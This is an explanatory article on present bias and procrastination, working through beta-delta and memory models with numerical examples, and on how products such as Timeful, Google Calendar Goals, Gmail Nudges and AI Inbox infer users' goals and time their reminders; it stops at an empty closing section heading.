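# Reminders and Nudges in Commercial Software: Present Bias, Users' Own Goals, and the Ethics of Steering Them

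## What is present bias, and why would software try to correct for it?

Many email, calendar and planning programs remind people to do things they have said they want to do, or seem to want to do. A program may bring an old message back to the top of the inbox, or ask when its user plans to finish a report. Behavioural economists helped build some of these products. The idea from their field most relevant to the products is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to costs and rewards that arrive now, so that people's later choices conflict with their plans.

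Suppose someone receives an email from a former colleague asking for advice and wants to answer it. A decent answer takes half an hour of slightly tedious thought, and the goodwill it earns comes later. On Monday the recipient decides to write it on Tuesday, and on Tuesday decides that Wednesday would be better. Nothing about the email has changed, and the recipient never decided against replying.

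### The beta-delta formula

Economists usually model patience with exponential discounting: every further day of delay shrinks the value of a cost or reward by the same factor, δ (delta). Someone with a low δ is impatient, but consistently so, and ranks two future dates the same way whenever the question comes up. Real people often don't. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), ask the reader to imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February virtually everyone would pick the seven hours. When 1 April arrives, most people are apt to put the work off and do the eight. (This is an appeal to the reader's own experience. The data come further on.)

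Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed a simple way to capture the pattern in 1968, David Laibson took it up in the 1990s, and O'Donoghue and Rabin applied it to tasks that people put off. It adds one number to the standard model:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how good or bad today is, u₁ is the same for tomorrow, and so on. U is the value of the whole stream, as judged today. β (beta) is the factor by which a present-biased person discounts everything after today. A β of 1 means no present bias, which gives the standard model.

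With β at 0.8 and δ at 1, the April example isolates the effect of present bias from ordinary impatience. In February, both dates are in the future, so both amounts of work are multiplied by 0.8, and the seven hours weigh less than the eight (5.6 against 6.4). On 1 April, the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 6.4, so the person now prefers to wait.

### The unanswered email in numbers

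Suppose that replying to the colleague costs 6 units of effort on the day of writing and brings a benefit worth 10 one day later. Keep β at 0.8 and δ at 1. From where the recipient stands on Monday:

- replying today is worth 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2
- replying tomorrow looks worth 0.8 × (10 − 6) = 3.2
- never replying is worth 0

Replying tomorrow therefore looks better than replying today, and it looks better again on Tuesday and every other day that week. Ericson (2014) proves in *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* that, when a task takes the same effort each day, a person who trusts their memory and doesn't foresee that they will keep delaying will put it off until the last moment if there is a deadline, and forever if there isn't. Someone who knows they might forget by tomorrow has a reason to reply today.

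The size of the bias matters little here. With β at 0.99, replying today is worth 3.9 and replying tomorrow looks worth 3.96, so the email still goes unanswered. Whether waiting reduces the benefit matters more. If the benefit of the reply shrank by 1.5 for each day of delay, replying tomorrow would be worth 0.8 × (8.5 − 6) = 2, exactly as much as replying today, and with any steeper loss the person would reply at once. This kind of person never gets round to dull tasks with no particular date.

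Calling the outcome a mistake requires a standard for judging it, which is hard to choose when a person's preferences differ from one day to the next. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the long-run perspective, which is roughly what the person would want if they looked at all the days from outside and weighted them equally. By that standard the reply is worth 10 − 6 = 4, and the procrastinator loses all of it. In this example, the outcome is also a mistake by the recipient's preferences on any single day, because they would always rather reply at once (2) than never (0), yet they never reply.

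### Naive and sophisticated people

The figure of 3.2 depends on the person believing that they will send the reply tomorrow. A naive person believes this because they do not foresee their own future present bias. A sophisticated person does foresee it, and knows that tomorrow's choice will look just like today's. If they expect to keep postponing forever, the alternative to replying now is worth 0, so they reply now. If they have good grounds to expect that they will reply on Friday, say because the colleague needs it by then, they can safely wait until Friday. Many people are presumably somewhere in between, aware of the bias but underestimating it.

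O'Donoghue and Rabin show how much the two types' outcomes can differ when the loss from delay grows. In their example, someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that week's film at the cinema. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The person's β is one half.

A person without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday. The naive person compares a loss of 3 now with half of 5 next week, and waits. They wait again when the comparison is 5 against half of 8, and again when it is 8 against half of 13, so they miss the best film of the month. The sophisticated person works backwards and sees that on the third Saturday they would wait and lose 13. On the second Saturday they therefore compare 5 with half of 13 and write the report, after a delay of one week instead of three.

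O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude from cases like this that, when a task has immediate costs, a small present bias can severely harm only naive people. But when the reward comes first, as with a treat one ought to save for later, sophisticated people give in sooner than naive people because they foresee that they will give in eventually anyway.

Not all the evidence fits the prediction about tasks. In *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, Cerrone and Lades (2017) sorted participants into types using a new measure of their own and had them do a tedious task on one of three dates. The sophisticated participants did it significantly later than the naive ones, the reverse of what the model implies. The measure or the model could be wrong, but in either case the result is a reason to treat the two types as a way of thinking about procrastinators rather than an established classification.

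### Does present bias show up in measurements?

For a long time, researchers measured present bias by offering people a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. Money is a poor test because people can borrow and save, so they need not enjoy a payment on the day they receive it. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2015, used work instead.

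The experiment ran for seven weeks with 102 students at Berkeley. They did dull tasks, copying out blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris. In the first week, they divided tasks between the second and third weeks at several exchange rates between the two. In the second week, just before starting the work, they made the same choices again, and a random draw then determined which choice they had to carry out. Everyone who finished received $100 at the end regardless of how they had divided the work, so the choices affected only the timing of the effort.

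Participants assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the sooner date when choosing a week ahead, but 24.1, or 9.3% fewer, when choosing on the day itself. That corresponds to a β of about 0.89 for effort, compared with 0.97 or higher for money in the same group. A person's bias over money also barely predicted their bias over work.

People can change their minds about a boring task for many reasons, but a second part of the experiment makes present bias a good explanation here. Participants could make their earlier choice very likely to be the one that counted. When this was free, 59% took it, and they were mostly the people with more reason to do so. They had earlier cut their work by 3.6 tasks on the day, compared with only 0.9 for the others. But when it cost 25 cents, 91% preferred to stay flexible.

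*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles that used this kind of allocation task. It found that people were present-biased on average, though results differed widely between studies and the bias was modestly over-reported. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies and put β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards, with effort somewhere between money and rewards such as food. The 0.8 in the email example implies a slightly stronger bias than Augenblick and colleagues found for work, but it is not unreasonable.

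The laboratory figures may also understate present bias. In many experiments, including the Berkeley one, each choice has only a small chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to take effect.

### The rival explanation: optimism about time

Someone can keep postponing an email without any present bias, perhaps because they sincerely expect Tuesday to be quiet and it never is. This error is closely related to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things will take. *Time's Influence* (Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei, 2026), a systematic review of time-related biases, lists the planning fallacy separately from present bias.

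Optimism and naive present bias look identical from the outside, because in both cases a person plans to work and then postpones it. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, distinguish them by telling people about their own record. An optimist who learns that last week's plan collapsed should make a more realistic plan. A naive present-biased person still has the same β when the work arrives, so they should put off just as much as before, but their willingness to restrict their own future choices should change.

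The researchers tested this on 209 undergraduates over two weeks. On Monday morning each student divided ten tedious tasks between Monday and Wednesday evening, and on Monday evening they could choose again. At the start of the second week about half of them received a neutral summary of what they had done, including how their actual bedtimes compared with their predictions. (Participants went to bed 38 minutes later than planned, on average.)

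Both predictions came true. Among students who had put work off in the first week, the summary reduced how much they put off in the second, which present bias alone cannot explain. It also made them willing to do more extra work in exchange for a binding plan, as present bias predicts. Breig and colleagues then classified the informed students who had changed their first-week plan, though I would not rely on the resulting shares: 39% behaved like optimists, 25% like present-biased people, 21% like both and 15% like neither.

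 Only about three in ten students departed from their first plan at all, and half of those moved work earlier rather than later, so the percentages describe a few dozen people at most. In 2023 the same economists registered a plan for a follow-up experiment, *Why Do People Change Their Work Plans?*

### What software can do about it

A naive procrastinator has little reason to look for help, because they expect to do the task tomorrow. Setting up a reminder also takes a little effort now and only helps later, so present-biased people can put that off too, as Ericson points out. These are the basic reasons to build the help into a program that people already have open.

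Much of that help takes the form of a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that alters behaviour without removing options or changing prices much. One powerful nudge is the default, the setting that applies if the user does nothing. If an email program flags unanswered messages unless the user switches the feature off, even people who would never have got round to switching it on will see the flags.

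A reminder is a message or display that brings a task back to mind, and an anticipated reminder is one the person knows in advance will come. Reminders are the natural remedy for limited attention, which means failing to act because the task does not come to mind, rather than because one is putting it off. They do much less for the recipient in the example, who remembers the email well, because a reminder on Tuesday does not change the 2 or the 3.2.

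A planning prompt has people choose when and where they will act. Specific plans make people more likely to remember to act, but can also make them miss other ways to reach their goal. In one experiment described in Scientific American, participants had planned to look up an actor's birth date on the film site IMDb. When they ended up on Wikipedia instead, about two thirds overlooked the answer there.

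Commitment devices, which people use to restrict or penalise their own later choices, go further than any of these. Gülüm Taş and colleagues found them to be the most common remedy for present bias in the research they reviewed. In the email example, a penalty of more than 1.5, imposed the day after a missed reply, would be enough to get the reply written today. But naive people see no need for a commitment device, and the Berkeley students would pay very little for one.

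Non-binding goals may still help. Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger, in *Self-Set Goals Are Effective Self-Regulation Tools*, had people set a goal for an online task either a few days ahead or right at the start. The early goals were higher, and the people who set them did more work, even though they revised their goals when the time came. This gives some support to software that records what a person wanted last week and shows it to them today.

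Such software first has to identify what the person wanted. Sometimes the user has told the product their aim, which is a stated goal. Often the product has only an inferred goal, one it attributes to the user from their behaviour or messages. An email left unanswered for three days is weak evidence of what its recipient wanted. They may be present-biased, may have been too optimistic about when they would reply, or may have forgotten. They may also be sensibly waiting for a free afternoon, or may have decided that the colleague can manage without them. A record of past plans would help someone who is too optimistic, and a reminder would help someone who forgot, but someone who has decided not to reply needs no help.

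## How do email and calendar products decide when to remind someone?

To remind someone about a colleague's email at a useful moment, a program needs evidence that they want to reply and some sign that they haven't yet. It then has to choose when and how to show the reminder, and its designers have to decide what happens if the recipient ignores it. Google and Microsoft have described enough of their work to show how this works in practice.

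### Asking people for their goals

The most direct method is to ask the user. Timeful, an iPhone calendar app released in July 2014, did this. Its founders were Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist at Duke University, Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Jacob Bank, a Stanford doctoral student who became its chief executive. According to The Next Web's *Timeful for iPhone uses behavioral science* (2014), the three decided to turn the findings of a joint research project into a product. Bank told the site that Timeful's job was to find time for "things you said you want to do".

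Users entered their tasks, connected their existing calendars, and picked from a ready-made list of healthy or happy activities. *This app can help you read this article without getting distracted* (Lev-Ram, 2014) mentions running, flossing and calling one's parents as examples. All of these inputs count as stated goals, but the company wrote the list of activities, and someone who would never have put flossing on a to-do list might well tick it when it appears on a screen.

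Google bought Timeful in May 2015. In the announcement, *Time is on your side*, Gawley (2015), a director of product management at Google, gave exercising three times a week and calling the bank by next Tuesday as examples of what users could enter. Unlike the call, exercise has no deadline, so it is the sort of task that a naive present-biased person can postpone forever.

In April 2016, Google added a feature called Goals to its Calendar app for phones. A user chose an aim such as "Work out more" and answered a few questions, including "How often?" and "Best time?" (Google, 2016). Calendar then found free time and booked the sessions.

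Asking users for information requires effort from them. Lev-Ram found that Timeful took some getting used to, and that its suggestions should in theory improve as people spent more time entering their preferences. The reviewer at The Next Web would have had to change their habits dramatically, because they often left busy hours blank in their calendar and the app would have treated those hours as free.

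### Finding goals in people's messages

An email program can infer what users intend to do without asking them, because their messages are already full of promises and requests. Someone who writes "I'll send the report by end of day" has stated a goal to a colleague. The software still has to infer that goal, but the message is much better evidence of it than three days without a reply.

Commitment detection is the task of finding sentences in which an email's sender promises to do something. *Domain Adaptation for Commitment Detection in Email* (Azarbonyad, Sim and White, 2019), a Microsoft project, counts only promises that could go on the sender's to-do list or deserve a reminder. The researchers took sentences from two public collections of company email, one from the energy company Enron and the other from a defunct technology firm known as Avocado. Two paid annotators saw each sentence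 highlighted within its email and judged whether it contained a specific action that the sender still had to do. A third settled disagreements.

The researchers then trained a simple statistical model on the labelled sentences, using the frequency of single words and of two- and three-word phrases. In the Enron emails, the strongest signs of a promise included "I will", "let you know" and "call you".

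Only about 5% of the labelled Enron sentences contained a promise, even though the researchers had added sentences that were likely to contain one. The Enron model had a precision of 0.80 (80% of the sentences it flagged were promises) and a recall of 0.77 (it found 77% of the promises). In a thousand sentences like these, with about 51 promises among them, it would find 39 promises, miss 12 and wrongly flag 10 other sentences.

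When the researchers trained a model to detect promises in one company's email and tested it on the other's, precision fell below 0.8 in both directions, and recall fell to 0.69 in one. Microsoft's plain-language account of the work, *Email overload*, explains that a model trained on Enron's email can give too much weight to words like "gas" and "energy". The researchers' best remedy was a neural network trained to recognise promises but to be bad at telling which company a message came from. With some labelled sentences from the second company, it recovered most of the lost accuracy. By then Microsoft already offered commitment detection in Cortana, its digital assistant.

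Besides finding a promise in an email, a reminder system has to detect whether the sender has already kept it. In one example from Azarbonyad and colleagues, an Enron employee writes that they will forward a message to a colleague named Dan Reck. If the employee forwarded it a minute later, a reminder the next morning would be a nuisance. The researchers leave the detection of completed tasks to future work.

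Newer detectors extract more detail. The one in *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises that AI agents make to their users, records who is supposed to do what, and whether a date or an event should trigger the action. A program that reminds people of their own promises would need the same information.

Requests are harder to spot than promises when people are polite. *Lost in the Request* (2026), which examines how variations in wording disrupt AI agents that handle email, lists ten indirect ways of asking for something. One is to mention that somebody else asked you the question and you couldn't answer it. A colleague who wants advice might write that, and a program that looks for question marks would miss it.

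Gmail has relied on a broader set of cues. In 2018 it added Nudges, a feature that brings back messages that may need a reply. In *5 ways the new Gmail can help you get more done*, Izatt (2018), a product manager for Gmail, explained that Nudges used machine learning and cues "like frequent contacts" to pick out higher-priority messages. Favoring frequent contacts seems sensible for most office email, but it would make Nudges less likely to pick out a message from a former colleague who writes once a year.

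AI Inbox, which Google announced in January 2026, goes further by using Gemini, Google's family of AI models, to turn a mailbox into a short briefing. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, AI Inbox identifies the people who matter to the user from whom they email often, their contacts list and relationships it can infer from the text of messages. Later that year Google introduced Workspace Intelligence for business customers, which draws on documents and slides as well as email. Google promises that Gemini will know "what's important to you", according to Android Central's *Workspace Intelligence is Google's agentic AI era for true assistance with Gemini* (2026).

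Most of the to-dos in Google's examples for AI Inbox, such as a bill due tomorrow or a dentist's appointment, start with someone other than the user. An incoming email is direct evidence of what its sender wants, but the software has to infer whether the recipient wants it too, as they probably do with the bill.

### Noticing that a reply is late

Most emails never get a reply and don't need one, so a missing reply alone is weak evidence that someone needs a reminder. In *Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior*, Sarrafzadeh, Awadallah and colleagues (2019) studied what people do with messages they read and leave for later. They interviewed 15 Microsoft employees and analysed two weeks of activity logs from 40,000 business users of Outlook, Microsoft's email program.

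All 15 employees said they often left emails for later. The main reason was the effort a message required, followed by who had sent it, how many other people had received it, how busy the employee was and how urgent it seemed. Some delays were deliberate. One employee sometimes waited because they didn't want to "come across as too available", and others delayed replying to group emails because someone else might deal with them.

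Because the logs contained no message text, the researchers defined deferral by users' actions alone. They counted a message as deferred if the user read it in one session and replied to it or forwarded it in a later one. A session ended after ten minutes of inactivity. By this measure, 16% of active users deferred at least one message on a typical weekday. The measure excludes the naive procrastinator described in the previous section, because it doesn't count emails that are never answered.

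The researchers also tried to predict which messages people would come back to, using about 10,500 emails that users had flagged or marked as unread, the clearest signs in the logs that someone means to return. Users replied to or forwarded only about 14% of these in a later session. That is strikingly low, even though some users presumably answered after the two weeks were up or went to see the sender in person.

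Sarrafzadeh and colleagues' model used the length of the message, the number of unhandled emails, the user's meetings and dozens of other details. It found 65% of the messages that users went on to answer or forward, but three quarters of its selections were wrong. The researchers call this performance modest and suggest that email programs could use such a model to remind people about deferred messages.

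Better accuracy wouldn't solve the problem with that use, because the model predicts which messages people will come back to, and they come back to many of those without a reminder. A reminder does most good when someone wants to answer a message but won't come back to it without one. In the logs, that person looks the same as someone who has decided not to answer.

Gmail's test for a late reply appears simpler. *AI-powered 'Nudge' respond reminders rolling out to the new Gmail* (Li, 2018) gives two examples of the text users see: "Received 3 days ago. Reply?" and "Sent 5 days ago. Follow up?" The second prompts the user to chase someone who hasn't replied. Google gave no rule for the number of days in its launch post, so we can only guess whether every message gets the same grace period.

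### Choosing the moment and showing the reminder

Timeful's founders put most of their effort into timing. They built a data model, the Intention Genome, that broke each activity into basic components and classified it. An algorithm called Intention Rank used machine learning to rank activities for the free slots in the user's day. Ariely had found that many people spend their most productive hours on things like checking Facebook, so the app let users mark those hours and scheduled important tasks in them. Users could also set how aggressively the app filled their free time.

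It is less clear how well this worked. A former adviser to Timeful recalls in *What I learned about productivity while reinventing Google Calendar* (2017) that it was meant to become an AI that tells people the best time to do what they intend to do. The adviser thinks the best time depends as much on a person's state of mind as on the clock, and did not know how close the company had come to working that out.

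The Microsoft employees had their own rules for timing. One saved easy emails for five-minute gaps and kept half-hour gaps for longer work. Another wanted every flag to show "what kind of later it is". A calendar program can detect the gaps if people keep their calendars up to date. Goals searched only the user's main calendar, so it could schedule a run during a child's school play if the play was on another calendar.

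Gmail's Nudges feature leaves part of the timing to the user. It moves an old message to the top of the inbox, with a bright orange prompt beside it, and the user sees it when they next check their inbox. An inbox normally shows the newest messages first, so without a nudge a three-day-old email may be out of sight.

Gmail's April 2018 redesign also included a snooze button, which Izatt (2018) recommended in *Stay composed* for emails that people "just can't get to right now". The user chooses when a snoozed email will come back, so it is an anticipated reminder, as is a session that Goals has already booked. A nudge is much less predictable, because the user doesn't know which messages Gmail will pick.

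AI Inbox puts its reminders on a separate page. According to 9to5Google (2026), the page has a greeting with a count of items, followed by "Suggested to-dos" and then "Topics to catch up on", which are important but need no immediate action. Each to-do shows the required action in bold and links to the email it came from, so people can check whether the software has understood the message.

The products also differ in who has to act first. Goals booked sessions only for people who had set a goal. Google turned Nudges on by default for everyone with the new Gmail, and people who didn't want it had to find two switches in the settings, one for replies and one for follow-ups. Gmail's current AI features depend on broader privacy settings, which raise separate questions about consent.

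### Learning from what people do next

People ignore many reminders, and a program can use that as information. Calendar's Goals feature did so openly. If a user added a meeting that clashed with a session, Calendar moved the session automatically. If the user postponed a session, Calendar found another time, and it used postponements and edits to choose different times in future.

Rescheduling works well for someone whose sessions fall at bad times, but it may not help someone with present bias. A person who postpones a run at seven in the morning may dislike early starts, or may postpone a run at any hour when it is time to start. Goals treated every postponement as evidence about the time, but a new time wouldn't help in the second case. Brueck (2016) pointed out at the launch, in *Google Calendar Wants to Be Your New Life Coach*, that users could still always put their goals off until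 tomorrow.

Google withdrew Goals in November 2022. A banner in the app had warned users that their goals would stop repeating and encouraged them to set up ordinary recurring events instead. People with work or school accounts could also book repeating "focus time", which declines meetings automatically. A recurring event keeps an activity such as a run on the calendar, but the user has to find the time and move the event when something clashes. Android Police interpreted the withdrawal as connected to Google's work on a single system for tasks across its apps. The withdrawal is poor evidence about whether Goals helped people.

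AI Inbox collects clearer responses. Since May 2026, users have been able to mark a task as done or dismiss an unhelpful suggestion (Kim, 2026, *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*). A dismissal indicates that the user doesn't want to do the task, whereas three days of silence could just mean that they haven't done it yet. But Kim, a vice president for product at Google, presented the buttons as a way to keep the page free of clutter. It is unclear whether Google also uses them to decide what to suggest next.

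### From reminding people to replying for them

The same update changed what a reminder contains. When an email needs a quick reply, AI Inbox now shows a draft next to the to-do, which the user can edit and send. If a task involves reviewing a document, a link to it appears there too.

In the model from the previous section, replying to the colleague took 6 units of effort. A draft can reduce that effort, which a bare reminder can't. Suppose a good draft cuts it to 2, the effort of checking and correcting the draft. With β at 0.8, replying today is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and replying tomorrow looks worth 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4. The naive recipient still waits, but waiting now looks better by only 0.4, down from 1.2. They would be indifferent if each day of delay reduced the benefit of the reply by 0.5, compared with 1.5 before. So drafts should help most with emails where delay reduces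 the benefit at least a little. They will help less if the advice is the hard part and the recipient has to supply it anyway.

Google plans to go further, in stages that Blake Barnes, who runs product management for Gmail, described in *Google's guru of Gmail* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At first the software suggests replies and the user decides what to send. Next it will suggest actions for the user to approve. Eventually users will be able to have it answer certain kinds of email automatically. Barnes stressed that handing over control would remain optional, and that Google could lose users' trust very quickly.

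Signs of the second step had appeared by the autumn of 2026. In *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026) searched the Gmail app's code and found labels for a "Start with Gemini" button, which would appear beside suggested tasks. Other labels read "Needs your input" and "Ready for review". From these they concluded that Gemini would work on a task by itself but wait for confirmation before sending an email or marking the task as complete. Companies often drop features at this stage, so the labels are evidence of what Google was building in October but do not guarantee a release.

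In May, Kim introduced Gemini Spark, a Google AI agent that works outside the inbox and can send emails and add calendar events for people. Users choose whether to turn it on, and Google designed it to ask them before it sends an email or adds an event.

Meanwhile, Google has been making its existing features available to more people. It first gave AI Inbox to a group of testers, then to subscribers on its most expensive AI plan, and in May to those on cheaper plans in the United States. *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026) reports that in October Google began extending AI Inbox to people who use Gmail through an employer or other organisation, though only in English and in the United States. *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* (Sood, 2026) reports a further expansion in November that covered summaries of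 long threads and help with writing, both of which leave the user to send the email.

### How much of this comes from research on present bias?

Ariely co-founded Timeful, and Brueck reports that he helped build Goals at Google. The former Timeful adviser says Goals was a Timeful feature that moved into Google Calendar. In Fortune (2017), Ariely describes his business ventures in general as attempts to apply research on "what kind of mistakes people make".

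Present bias is only one such mistake, and Ariely's public explanations of the two products mostly concerned others. He told Lev-Ram that deciding what to do with one's time is "a really complex computational problem". Lev-Ram's article attributes procrastination largely to the difficulty of weighing many tasks and estimating how long each will take, which leads people to fall back on whatever is easiest. In explaining Goals, Ariely argued that an intention to do something in an empty hour loses out to calendar entries that are "concrete and specific". Someone with no present bias could also lose that hour by letting meetings fill the week.

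Jacob Bank links Timeful to Nudges. He moved to Google when it bought Timeful, and a copy of his CV on Stackforce's *Jacob Bank* lists his first job there as integrating Timeful into Gmail and Calendar. Silicon Republic's *Boosted security and AI features* (2018) names him as Gmail's lead product manager at the time of the redesign. Li, in *Google hires former Gmail lead to be Chrome's new VP of Product*, credits his time in charge with several new features, including Nudges. Bank had worked with Ariely on the mistakes people make with their time and was running Gmail when Nudges appeared, so it is reasonable to suspect that the research had some influence, but this is an inference.

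At the time, the product team explained the feature in terms of forgetting. Google's *Gmail will now remind you to respond* (2018) introduced Nudges by saying that when an inbox is full, some emails "will inevitably slip through the cracks". Izatt asked readers how often they had read an email and forgotten to respond. Bank told The Verge that the redesign was aimed at "making people safer and more productive", as domain-b's *Host of new features added to Gmail* (2018) reports. The first two statements describe limited attention, and Bank's is too general to count for either explanation. The feature's name doesn't settle the question, because "nudge" was an everyday word for a gentle prompt long before economists took it up.

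Google did have its own behavioural economics group. Kristen Berman, who founded the consultancy Irrational Labs with Ariely in 2013, was on the group's founding team. The group worked with more than 26 teams, according to Financial Health Network's *Kirsten Berman*. This makes an influence on Gmail more plausible but doesn't show that there was one.

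## When does a reminder help someone who procrastinates, and when does it backfire?

Google introduced Nudges to address forgetting. People who put off an email are also more likely to forget it, because each day of delay gives them another chance to forget, so reminders could be especially useful to them. Ericson, an economist at Boston University, built a model of how forgetting and procrastination interact, circulated it in 2014 and published a revised version in 2017. In the model, a surprise reminder never does any harm, but a reminder that people know is coming can lead them to put off a task they would otherwise have done.

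Both results follow from the fact that a reminder works on memory alone and leaves β unchanged.

### How forgetting can make people act sooner

In Ericson's model, a person has some chance of forgetting the task each night, and once they have forgotten it, only a reminder can bring it back. Someone with a 90% chance of remembering a task overnight has an 81% chance of still remembering it after two nights and a 35% chance after ten.

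The model separates how good people's memory is from how good they think it is. They decide whether to put off a task based on how well they expect to remember it, but they get another chance to do it only if they actually remember.

In the example of the colleague's email, replying today was worth 2 and replying tomorrow looked worth 3.2. The second figure assumes that the recipient is certain to remember. If they think they will remember tomorrow with probability p, waiting looks worth only 3.2p, so a naive recipient replies today only if

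2 > 3.2p

which means that p must be below 0.625. For a task with effort c and benefit y, Ericson's general condition is

p < (βδy − c) / (βδ(δy − c))

The numerator is the value of acting today, and the denominator is the value that someone who is sure to remember places today on acting tomorrow.

The risk of forgetting therefore works much like a deadline. A naive person who knows they have a terrible memory replies on Monday, while one who trusts their memory puts off replying.

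People who are overconfident about their memory lose this protection. Ericson describes an earlier experiment in which participants' choices implied that they thought they had at least a 75% chance of remembering to claim a delayed payment, but only about half claimed it. Someone who believed they had a 75% chance of remembering the email would value waiting at 3.2 × 0.75 = 2.4 and put off the reply. If they knew the true chance was 50%, they would value waiting at 1.6 and reply at once.

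### Expected and unexpected reminders

Suppose the recipient thinks p is 0.5 and is about to reply on Monday. Then they notice that their email program will bring the message back on Tuesday. If they trust the program, p rises to 1, waiting looks worth 3.2 again, and they close the message.

The damage depends on whether more reminders follow. If Tuesday's reminder is the only one, the recipient would have to rely on their own memory after that, so they reply on Tuesday, a day late. If they know the program will show them the message every morning, p stays at 1 and they never reply. By the long-run standard, a reminder feature that works perfectly has then lost them the full 4 that the reply was worth.

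An unexpected reminder can't do this. On Monday the recipient still thinks that they may forget, so they reply. Someone with more faith in their memory would have waited anyway, and a surprise on Tuesday can only give them back a chance they might have lost. (The model leaves out annoyance, which is a real cost of reminders.)

People who expect a reminder are less likely to act straight away but more likely to remember if they wait. Ericson shows that the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of remembering for present-biased people who were already very likely to act soon. The benefit is greater than the harm when β is close to 1, meaning that present bias is weak. People with no present bias and an accurate view of their memory always gain from knowing a reminder is coming if the effort varies from day to day, because they can wait for a quiet afternoon without worrying about forgetting.

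Reminders can also hurt sophisticated people, who foresee their own delays. In one solution of the model, they reply with a fixed probability on each day they remember, set so that replying and waiting are equally attractive. With the numbers from the email example, no deadline and a 90% chance of remembering overnight, that daily probability is 19%, and they have a 69% chance of ever replying. If a reminder system raises their chance of remembering overnight to 95%, waiting becomes safer, so the daily probability drops to 9% and the chance of ever replying falls to 66%. A sophisticated person might therefore turn down a free reminder.

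By this reasoning, Gmail's snooze button carries a risk that its Nudges feature mostly avoids, because snoozing an email lets people put it off without fear of losing track of it. But products can't easily keep their reminders unexpected. Someone who has used Gmail for a year may have noticed that old messages tend to come back after a few days, and if they start to rely on this, the nudge becomes a reminder they expect.

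### When to send a single reminder

Deadlines make reminders much more useful to people who procrastinate. Suppose the colleague needs the advice by Friday, and the recipient has a 90% chance of remembering each night and knows it. From Monday to Thursday, waiting looks worth 3.2 × 0.9 = 2.88, so they wait. On Friday, replying is worth 2 and missing the deadline is worth 0, so they reply if they still remember, which has a 66% chance.

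An unexpected reminder on Friday morning raises the chance to 100%. The same reminder on Tuesday raises it only to 73%, because the recipient puts the email off again and has three more nights to forget it.

Ericson simulated a similar problem with 15 periods, in which the benefit was 1 and the effort varied randomly between 0.4 and 0.6 from period to period. The simulated people had a 90% chance of remembering the task from one period to the next, and δ was 0.99. In the first period, 74% of those without present bias did the task, compared with 19% of naive people with a β of 0.8.

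That is a large gap for a moderate bias. People in the model act when the effort falls below a cutoff, and a naive person's cutoff is β times that of someone without present bias. Someone without present bias has a 74% chance of acting, which implies a cutoff of about 0.55. With β = 0.8, the naive person's cutoff is 0.44, and the effort is below that only 19% of the time.

The best time for a single unexpected reminder was period 4 for people without present bias, because anyone who hadn't acted by then had probably forgotten, although the timing made little difference to them. For naive people, the best time was the last period. If reminded earlier, they were likely to put the task off again and possibly forget it again. The simulation's figures imply that roughly 30% of naive people would forget the task before doing it, compared with about 3% of people without present bias, so naive people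 have much more to gain from a well-timed reminder.

I would not take "wait until the last day" as general advice. In the simulation, the task is always worth doing on the last day, even for the naive people, because the effort never exceeds 0.6. A real last day may be full of meetings, and many of the emails people put off have no deadline.

### Why people put off setting up reminders

Calendars and to-do lists take little effort to use, so it is odd that people lose much by forgetting. Ericson's explanation starts with the simplest reminder system, writing a task down, which takes some effort now and guarantees that the person will remember it later. A person without present bias writes the task down immediately if they think the note is worth the effort. If they also judge their memory correctly, they never lose more by forgetting than the effort of making a note.

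A naive person agrees that a reminder is worth setting up, and plans to do it tomorrow. Ericson shows formally that if the effort of setting it up, w, is between βw* and w*, where w* is the most effort the reminder is worth, they make this plan every day and never carry it out. With β at 0.8 and a reminder worth ten minutes of effort, this would apply only to reminders that take between eight and ten minutes to set up, and few calendar apps take that long.

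The true range should be wider. The proof compares making the note today with never making it, but a naive person believes that the alternative is making it tomorrow, as Ericson's own discussion of the result recognises. Imagine a task that someone can do only on one particular day next month and will almost certainly forget without a note. After subtracting the effort of doing it, the task is worth 4, and making the note costs 2. If they have a 90% chance of remembering overnight, then:

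- making the note today is worth 0.8 × 4 − 2 = 1.2
- making it tomorrow looks worth 0.9 × 0.8 × (4 − 2) = 1.44

They wait, and the next day the figures are the same. In this example, they would make the note today only if the effort were less than about 1.1, even though a person without present bias would accept an effort of up to nearly 4.

People may also fail to set up reminders because they don't realise how much they need them. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, offered 2,306 online workers a bonus for completing a survey that would open between two days and six weeks later. Before the workers knew which bonus and delay they would get, the researchers measured how much they would pay for three reminder emails.

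People might pay little for reminders because they dislike getting them, so the researchers looked at how much more people would pay when the bonus was larger. When the bonus was $3 or $4, reminders raised completion by 29 percentage points, so an extra dollar of bonus should have made them worth about 29 cents more. The workers were willing to pay only 7 cents more. Across all conditions, they underestimated the effect of reminders by 84%.

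Present bias can't explain much of this undervaluation. The workers couldn't put the decision off, and applying a β of 0.8 to the later bonus would only reduce 29 cents to 23. Procrastination may still matter in daily life, where people can put off setting up a reminder until tomorrow. But someone who undervalues reminders this much may never plan to set one up. Both explanations are reasons for software to set up reminders for people, though they don't settle whether it should ask first.

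### A field test of announced reminders

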